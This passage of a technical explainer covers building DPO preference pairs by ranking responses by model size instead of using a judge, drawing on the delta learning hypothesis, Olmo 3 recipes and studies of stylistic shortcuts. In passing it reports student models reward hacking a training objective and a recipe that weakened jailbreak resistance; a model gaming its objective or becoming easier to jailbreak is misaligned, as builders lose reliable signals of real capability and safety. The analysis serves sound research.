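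The same effort could instead go into collecting more prompts. The Tülu 3 team found new prompts more useful than extra pairs from old ones, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite with their set loss. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B did better with the set loss and a quarter of the prompts than with DPO and half the prompts, although both used about the same number of responses. The set loss also beat DPO at every checkpoint when training time was equal. These tests cover one student model and one benchmark, so they are only a reason to try several responses per prompt when prompts are scarce.

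A well-chosen pair is still the sensible starting point for most builders. If several scored responses already exist, the next option to try is DPO on all pairs except near-ties, or a loss that weights pairs by their score gaps. The exact order is worth using only if the judge reproduces it when ranking the responses again. Chains from Refine-n-Judge need extra care because the judge's verdicts are least certain for the last answers in the chain, and the Plackett-Luce loss starts by choosing among those answers. A set loss avoids deciding between the last two answers if both are placed in the chosen set.

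## Ranking by model size instead of a judge

In all the rankings so far, a judge, a reward model or a program compares the responses. A builder can skip this step by fixing the order before generating any responses. A larger model writes the chosen response to every prompt, and a smaller one writes the rejected response. This method relies on the larger model being better on average, but the smaller model will sometimes write the better response, so some labels will be wrong.

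### A forerunner with three OpenAI models

In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) avoided paying for a judge by ranking responses from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 according to the models' order on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They estimated that having GPT-4 annotate the five million examples behind Orca, an instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, would have cost $150,000.

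They used Alpaca's 52,000 instruction-tuning prompts, which already had InstructGPT's answers, and added answers from the other two models. They then trained LLaMA 7B with DPO on each pairing. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to a LLaMA model trained with SFT on ChatGPT's or GPT-4's answers.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's win rate over rejected model | Student against SFT on ChatGPT | Student against SFT on GPT-4 |
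|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% | 32.8% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the first pairing worked best because it has the fewest wrong labels. That can't fully explain the results, because the third pairing produced the weakest student even though, by the leaderboard, it has fewer wrong labels than the second. GPT-4's better answers probably helped too.

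These students started from the raw LLaMA model, and none beat SFT on GPT-4's answers. DPO worked better on a student already trained with SFT. After three passes of SFT on GPT-4's answers, the student won 62.1% of comparisons with the GPT-4 baseline, and one pass of DPO raised this to 66.5%. For Orca 13B, more SFT on GPT-4's answers left the win rate against ChatGPT almost unchanged, going from 50.8% to 50.4%, while DPO raised it to 55.0%.

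The same pairs failed badly as training data for a reward model. When Xu and colleagues used that reward model for reinforcement learning, the student began to write gibberish and won no comparisons. The reward model gave a nonsensical recipe 34.6 points and a coherent one 22.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

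They also tested whether the order of the pairs matters. They called pairs with a wide gap between the models easy and pairs with a narrower gap hard, and gradually replaced one kind with the other during training. The figures are win rates against SFT on ChatGPT's answers, on AlpacaEval and on 218 prompts from the WizardLM test set:

| Pairs at the start → pairs at the end | AlpacaEval | WizardLM |
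|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT throughout | 70.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT → ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| The reverse | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT → GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| The reverse | 70.1% | 72.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that starting with easy pairs helps, but this table gives only weak support for such a curriculum. Starting with easy pairs beats the reverse order in two of four comparisons. It beats the GPT-4 baseline in all four, but only one margin is wide (57.4% to 47.4% on WizardLM). Gao and colleagues later found that shuffling their selected pairs made little difference.

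### The delta learning hypothesis

GPT-4 was far stronger than LLaMA 7B, so its answers unsurprisingly made good chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) examines whether pairs can help when even the chosen response is no better than the student's own responses.

Let $\mu(x, y)$ measure how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

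1. Low absolute quality: the chosen response is no better than what the student can already produce, so SFT on it harms the student or at best does not help.
2. Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair makes the student better than the chosen response.

The idea is that the difference between the two responses indicates a direction of improvement, which the student can follow from wherever it already is. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails to help does not refute it.

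Geng and colleagues first removed the strongest models' responses from UltraFeedback. They dropped everything from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, at 1091. The two students, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had ratings of 1103 and 1176. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Student | Start | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
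|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT clearly did harm, cutting the larger student's IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO on the same data raised it to 81.1. The overall gain from DPO is much smaller, and the larger student's 0.6 points could be noise. GPT-4 had scored these responses, so the experiment supports learning from weak pairs but doesn't test model size as a label.

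### Bold headings and a weaker sibling

A second experiment used the number of bold section headings in a response in place of its quality. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for responses with an exact number of bold sections and checked the count with a program. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, it wrote 5.9 sections on average.

| Training | Sections afterwards |
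|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to prefer responses with three sections over responses with two made it write far more than three, whereas SFT on the same three-section responses reduced the number. Two control runs, one with the preference order reversed and one with equal section counts, show that the direction of the difference caused the increase.

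In the published example, the trained model bolds nearly every word. It learned from the pairs that more is better, but the pairs contained nothing about when to stop. This may not matter for a quality like accuracy, but a builder would not want the model to extrapolate length, formatting or enthusiasm in the same way.

The third experiment was closer to a real training recipe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning mixture. The larger model then trained on its own answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, so none of the chosen answers could exceed its own ability.

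| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the weaker model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the weaker model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The intended order improved scores on seven of the eight benchmarks, and reversing it lowered the average. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but the researchers chose the training settings using only GSM8K, so they did not tune for the other seven benchmarks. The test is also demanding because the student trains on no examples better than its own output.

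### A full recipe without a judge

Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data without any model larger than 3 billion parameters:

1. Take the original prompts and remove about 6,000 duplicates, which leaves 264,806.
2. Have Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen response.
3. Have Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct write every rejected response.
4. Train the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO for one pass, trying several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and dataset sizes.

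In one example from the data, the task is to find how many cupcakes remain after a girl brings 30 and gives one to everyone in class. The 3B model correctly counts 26 people and answers 4. The 1.5B model leaves out the teacher and the teacher's aide and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail or shows its reasoning where the smaller one gives only an answer.

Scoring with GPT-4o cost about $10,000 in the original recipe. The new recipe removes that cost and needs about 6% of the computation for writing responses. Geng and colleagues also tried two other pairs of small models:

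| Pairs | Chosen model's own average | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Student's average, 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

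The best small-model pairs matched the original data. They scored 0.4 points higher, but that lead means little because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds, following the Tülu 3 team. The recipe also raised the OLMo 2 7B SFT model's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. The Tülu student scored 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, instead of DPO.

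Although Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student on average, it is not weak in mathematics. It scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2, so the gain in mathematics could come partly from better examples. Other results fit the hypothesis more closely. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2 on GSM8K, yet its answers helped raise the student from 76.0 to 79.8. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 31.5, about half the student's 61.2, but the student still scored 62.0 after training on its answers.

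To test the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs from the two Qwen models, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule, so using a paid judge did not improve the result here. Its AlpacaEval answers were also about 200 characters longer than those of the student trained with the size rule, probably because GPT-4o favours longer responses. The size rule did not favour longer responses in this dataset. Chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

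### How far apart the two models should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 prompts for each pair and trained the Tülu student on it. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5.

The student's average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The exceptions are useful to a builder:

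- When Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen responses, the student gained less than the gap predicted. It was the only chosen model substantially weaker than the student.
- When the 72B model was chosen over the 32B or 14B model, the student got worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect that pushing down excellent rejected responses taught the student to avoid good behaviour.

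Once the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, the student had already trained on answers from GPT-4o and people, so it had less to gain from further SFT.

### A proof for a much simpler model

Geng and colleagues also prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, in a setting far simpler than a language model. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and the task is to sort inputs into two classes separated by a flat boundary. The student and both teachers are logistic regressions, and each model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its boundary and the true one.

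Both teachers label every input. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels over the worse teacher's, even where the better teacher is wrong. Inputs where the teachers agree have no effect. On average, each training step moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one by the same amount. Since the better teacher is closer to the truth, this movement has a component that points towards the truth, however bad both teachers are.

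The movement also carries the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three models, each scaled to length one, that are perpendicular to the truth. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle$$

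The left side, the useful signal, grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is large when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does. Errors that both teachers share cancel out.

The theorem states that if this condition holds and $d$ is large enough, training with a suitable step size, batch size and stopping point improves the student with high probability. A second result shows that most pairs of teachers meet the condition when $d$ is large, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs meet the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

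If the three models' errors are completely unrelated, the same geometry gives a best possible accuracy of 80.2% for that student. If training continued indefinitely, accuracy would fall to 57%, below both teachers. The proof therefore explains why weak pairs can move a model in the right direction and why training has to stop early enough, but not why a language model gains six points.

Its assumptions also leave out much of what happens in practice. It uses a simplified loss that never levels off, and its random teachers make unrelated errors. Real language models learn from much of the same text and are likely to share mistakes.

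### When the larger model is not better

A larger model can be worse at something that matters. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, meaning that a cleverly written prompt can more easily make it ignore its safety training. Always preferring the larger model's answers could then teach the wrong lesson. The Tülu SFT model started with an average score of 90.1 for resisting jailbreaks:

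| Pairs | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | – | 79.1 |

The pair with the reversed gap lowered resistance the most, and Geng and colleagues suspect the reversal is why. But the Llama pair also lowered resistance, even though its larger model was the safer one. The researchers suggest that the shared Tülu 3 prompts may be part of the cause. The student still refused openly unsafe requests about as often as before, so a builder who tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

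Size is also a noisy label on hard questions. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known answers for seven pairs of models, each pair from one family. In most pairs of responses, both answers were wrong, and only 17.6% to 23.6% had one right and one wrong. In that group, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, so about a third of the reasoning labels were wrong. In one model family trained for search, pairing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one did not improve a stronger student.

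DPO with noisy labels also improved reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which compares two sources of preference pairs. In the strong set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses, and the chosen one reached the right answer while the rejected one did not. In the weak set, the chosen response came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model, with no check of the answers. SFT on the strong set's chosen responses improved the student and SFT on the weak set's harmed it, but DPO improved it by a similar amount with either set.

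### Olmo 3's reasoning models

Olmo 3 is the largest documented use of the shortcut. Its reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and Ettinger and colleagues had few openly available models that could supply such text. A pool like Tülu 3's was therefore impractical. They built the data from two models:

1. Collect 200,000 prompts, mostly from the instruction-tuning mixture for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model. UltraFeedback supplied 32,778 more varied prompts, and a smaller dataset another 1,089.
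2. Have Qwen3 32B write each chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B each rejected one, both with reasoning switched on.
3. Filter only the chosen responses, for unsuitable topics as well as for claims to be another company's model.
4. Remove prompts that overlap with the benchmarks.

Testing prompt mixes on long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so the team tested only the three mixes that had worked best in experiments with ordinary answers. They generated reasoning for the prompts in those mixes and kept the mix that worked best.

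They trained with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h(y_l)\right)$$

If the log-ratio were not divided by response length, a long response could dominate the margin just because it has more tokens. The division also explains why $\beta$ is 5, when ordinary DPO often uses 0.1. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier on the log-ratio is only 0.005. The 7B model was trained on 150,000 pairs and the 32B model on all 200,000.

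The chosen model was stronger than the student, so this is not delta learning in the strict sense. On the ten benchmarks in the development test, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, the student started at 70.3, and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1. SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses still lowered all the student's scores, so a drop after SFT doesn't prove that the chosen responses are worse than the student's own.

These are the final models' scores before and after DPO:

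| Benchmark | 7B: SFT → DPO | 32B: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 60.6 | 70.5 → 74.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 → 24.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
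| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 30.0 → 28.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 |

The gains in coding and competition mathematics are large and appear at both sizes. The loss in following precise instructions also appears at both sizes, which suggests a real weakness of the data. In any given pair, the larger model's response does not necessarily obey a word limit better, and ranking by size does not test whether it does. Later reinforcement learning with automatic checks more than reversed the loss, raising IFEval to 88.2 for the 7B model and 89.0 for the 32B.

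The preference pairs seem to have extended the range of problems the student could solve, rather than only making it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. The team gave the DPO and SFT models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problems each model solved at least once. The DPO model solved more, even with many attempts.

### Adding judged pairs for the instruct model

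For the instruct model, which answers without visible reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues combined pairs ranked by model size with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Later work found that data from a single fixed pair of models can underperform, which is another reason to mix sources.

In their first attempt at judged pairs, they updated the older OLMo 2 pipeline with a better judge and a newer pool of models, but the student did no better than with the old data. They suspected that almost every model in the new pool was good, so the rejected responses were too close in quality to the chosen ones. To widen the gap, they included responses from weak models in every set of candidates and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

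| Preference data | MATH | IFEval | BigBenchHard | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and pool | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Plus weak models in every set | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 | 56.3 |
| Plus worst response as rejected | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 | 57.6 |
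| Both kinds of pair | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 | 60.4 |

Size-based pairs gave much better results on MATH, judged pairs gave better results on IFEval, and the blend kept both advantages. However, about two-thirds of the blend's 2.8-point lead in average score over size-based pairs alone comes from BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The blend scored 66.9 on that test, well above either source alone, and the team does not explain why.

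They also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations by extending prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. A model wrote follow-up requests for half of them, and related questions or paraphrases to serve as earlier turns for the other half. The chosen and rejected versions differ only in the final answer, so an earlier turn cannot make the comparison ambiguous. The final answers came from either GPT-4o (chosen) and GPT-3.5 (rejected) or Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected).

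### Keeping the answers short

Unlike the small Qwen 2.5 models, Qwen3 32B tended to write longer answers than its smaller partner. The chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. A student trained on this data would learn to write longer answers as well as better ones.

For the chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues removed pairs whose two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the student's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on tests like AIME and MATH, where longer reasoning helps. The team accepted the lower scores because people who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter answers.

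After reinforcement learning, however, the student with length control became the better model, and its training was more stable. The team attributes this to the limit of about 8,000 tokens on the 7B model's responses during reinforcement learning, since a concise model can do more useful work within that limit.

### Prompt mixes and early stopping

To choose the instruct model's prompts, the team started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000, in which real chatbot conversations made up at most 35%. They tested subsets from each domain on their own, then mixed 50,000 prompts from a single domain with 50,000 from the general sample. Some results were counterintuitive. For example, adding coding prompts lowered the coding scores, possibly because a domain helps only if the two models' answers differ there in a useful way. Finally, the team tested nine hand-made mixes, which did better than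 the uniform sample.

More pairs did not always help either. With size-based pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the others began to decline. Because the best dataset size varied by skill, the team trained on several sizes and compared the results. They used about 260,000 pairs for the 7B instruct model, well past the point where scores on two of the tests had peaked. That number came from the full blend with its own learning rate, so anyone using different data would have to repeat the search. The search should also cover behaviour that ordinary benchmarks miss, such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users too readily, which later work examined in Olmo 3.

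## How a fixed pair of models leaves stylistic shortcuts in the data

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference in style between the two models also predicts the label. A student model can then lower its DPO loss by copying the bold text or long introductions of the chosen responses, without getting better at the task. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong such a shortcut can be. In the paper's experiments, students improved far less when trained on responses from a single pair of models than on judged responses from many models.

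### How well one habit predicts the label

Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. The chosen model uses it in a share $p$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $q$. Now try to guess which of two responses is the chosen one by looking only for lists. If just one response has a list, pick that one. If both or neither do, toss a coin. When the models write independently, the guess is right with probability

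$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

If the chosen response has a list with probability $p = 0.9$ and the rejected response has one with probability $q = 0.3$, only the chosen response has a list in 63% of pairs. In another 34%, both have one or neither does. Picking the response with the list, and guessing at random when the two match, is therefore right 63% + 17% = 80% of the time. If the rejected model uses lists more often, the best guess is the response without one, so accuracy depends on the absolute difference $|p - q|$.

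The formula does not require the two responses in a pair to be independent. Let $f$ be 1 for a response with a list and 0 for one without, with $f_c$ and $f_r$ its values for the chosen and rejected responses. The chance of a right guess on a single pair is $(1 + f_c - f_r)/2$, and its average over pairs depends only on $p$ and $q$. The formula therefore also holds for judged data, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that contain a list.

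Running the same two models on another 100,000 prompts of the same kind would not change the difference, because $p$ and $q$ are properties of the models. The student also starts learning the feature immediately, since the push towards a feature in the first DPO step is proportional to its average difference, here 0.6. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the same point about style in general. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe a second route, in which a style feature correlates with real quality and gains some of its predictive power. That route also depends only on the source of the data, not on the amount.

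An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics, where the chosen model uses lists in 90% of responses and the rejected model in 30%, and the other half are chat, where the rates are reversed. Overall, both models use lists 60% of the time, so the formula gives 50%, or chance. Within each domain it still gives 80%, and the student can easily tell a mathematics problem from a chat message.

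With a pool of models, the difference $p - q$ varies from pair to pair, and the accuracy of the guess depends only on the average difference. If the difference is 0.6 for a third of the pairs, −0.3 for another third and zero for the rest, the average is 0.1 and the guess is right 55% of the time. This works only if the models vary within each domain. A pool also can't remove habits that better models share, such as writing longer answers, or habits that the judge rewards.

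Judges reward formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared responses that had a certain kind of formatting with copies that lacked it. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the formatted version's win rate was 89.5% for bold text and 75.8% for lists, where an unbiased judge would be near 50%.

A student can also learn from more than one feature. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained classifiers to recognize which model had written a text. With four models from different families, accuracy was 96.3%, and it was still 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph and 91.4% when they had to write plain text. Accuracy was lower for models from the same family, ranging from 63.1% to 85.5% for pairs of Qwen 2.5 models between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Some of the features the classifiers used may reflect real differences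 in quality, but when the pair is fixed, a student can predict the label just by recognizing which model wrote each response.

### Single pairs against judged data

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but generated new responses from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. Each student model trained for 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step, using the same length-normalized loss as Olmo 3.

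The first pair treated Qwen3 4B's responses as preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's, and was tested on six students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All six did better with the judged data than with the single pair, and three scored lower after training on the single pair than before. Much of the difference came from IFEval, but five of the six still did better with the judged data when that benchmark was excluded.

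To check that the choice of pair was not the cause, they tried four more pairs. They also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the student for which the Allen Institute had designed the prompts. Its gains are averages over four benchmarks. The last column shows the average gain of Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B over seven benchmarks.

| Source of responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference, characters | Gain, OLMo2-1B-SFT | Average gain, four other students |
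|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged data | 55% | 64 | +4.80 | +2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 | +0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 | +0.95 |

On average, the five single pairs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 0.14 points, while the judged data raised it by 4.80. On GSM8K alone, the single pairs raised the score by 0.50 points and the judged data raised it by 6.29.

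Length is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but it cannot fully explain why fixed pairs did worse than the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs have no length shortcut and still did far worse.

Style may not fully explain the results. In all three pairs that harmed OLMo2-1B-SFT, the rejected model was better than the student at school mathematics. The student scores 51.9 on GSM8K, while the rejected models score 67.5 (OLMo 2 1B Instruct) and 79.5 (Gemma 2 9B). This may be the harm Geng and colleagues suspected when their rejected responses were too good.

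### Evidence that students learned style

Curci and colleagues looked for shortcuts other than length in answers to GSM8K problems. They trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses using 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs with little difference in length, and 100% for a second pair, which they picked as an extreme case.

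These scores show that the shortcut exists, at least in school mathematics, but not that it harmed the student models. The classifier test covers only two single-pair datasets, so the judged data has no score for comparison. Formatting can also be part of quality. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker the prompt asks for would appear in both responses and so predict nothing, but a small model may omit it more often, which is a real fault.

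The training logs add some evidence. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the student's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. It was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with judged data, although the benchmark scores were lower. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the student improves at the training objective but not at the tasks. They treat the quality gap as equal in both datasets, which is doubtful because different models wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B is so much better than Qwen3 0.6B that a student could rank their responses correctly by quality, so the high accuracy is suspicious only because benchmark scores did not rise with it.

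Single-pair data also needed lower learning rates. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often degraded the students badly, and $10^{-7}$ often worked best, so the team extended the search down to $10^{-8}$ for these datasets, which made the comparison fairer. The low rates may also explain why so many of the gains are close to zero, since a student trained at a very low rate hardly changes.

### Nine models without a judge

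If the shortcut comes from having only two authors, adding more should weaken it. Curci and colleagues tested this without bringing in a judge:

1. Rank nine models by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Size is a poor guide across families, since Gemma 2 2B beats Qwen1.5 4B.
2. Divide the models into a high, a middle and a low tier of three each.
3. For each prompt, pick two of the tiers at random and one model from each. The response from the higher tier becomes the chosen one.

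| Student | Judged data | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The larger pool helped three of the four students, but all four still scored lower than they did with the judged data. Most of the improvement came from IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.11 points on IFEval and lost 3.11 on GSM8K. Without IFEval, training on data from the nine models gave higher scores than the average single pair for two students and lower scores for the other two.

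One reason may be that the tiers fix the label. A high-tier model always beats a middle-tier or low-tier one, so a student that could recognize which of the nine models wrote each response could predict every label. This shortcut is much harder to learn than one habit of one model, but it still exists. When a judge ranks the responses, the same model can win on one prompt and lose on the next, so its style predicts the label less reliably. The judge also corrects the labels of pairs in which the weaker model wrote the better response, and the experiment cannot separate these two advantages.

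### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a single pair can match the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo 2 7B's average by five points with one small Qwen 2.5 pair, but in the newer study no single pair raised OLMo2-1B-SFT, a student from the same family, by even one point. Ettinger and colleagues also got large gains on Olmo 3 from Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, a pair that did almost nothing for the students in the newer study.

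A judge's preference for style does not explain the earlier success, because the gain remains without AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the 11 benchmarks in the Tülu comparison that relies on a judge. On the other 10, the student averages 66.1 with either the small Qwen pair or the original Tülu 3 data, up from 61.7 before training.

The two studies differ in several other ways, any of which could matter:

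- Students: Geng and colleagues used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fresh from a strong SFT recipe. Most of the newer study's students are smaller, and all except OLMo2-1B-SFT are older models that their developers had already released as assistants.
- Generators: the earlier pairs came from neighbouring sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and the chosen responses were shorter on average. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B, the averages were 777 and 1,318 tokens.
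- Filtering: Curci and colleagues discarded responses that ran into the length limit. The earlier data probably kept some, which gave students an easy lesson about what not to do.
- Training: the earlier team tuned the number of pairs and kept the best of five random seeds, while the newer one trained for a fixed number of steps.

The decisive experiment would be to give both responses in every pair the same style without changing their content, then train again. If the gains returned, style would be the cause. Curci and colleagues consider this impractical for a large, varied dataset because the relevant features differ between domains and nobody can list them all in advance. Until someone tries it, their theory and measurements support caution about using a single pair of models, but don't rule it out. A model pair that worked for one student needs to be tested again before it is used for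 another.

### Length and format in trained models

Other experiments confirm that students absorb such habits, even from data with many authors. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. It measured their win rates against GPT-4's answers, first with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and then with references about as long as the student's answer.

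| Model size | Average words, before → after | Gain in win rate | Gain with matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 |

After DPO, answers were about 40% longer, and the gains shrank by between a sixth and a third once the lengths matched. DPO still improved these models, but an ordinary win rate overstates the improvement.

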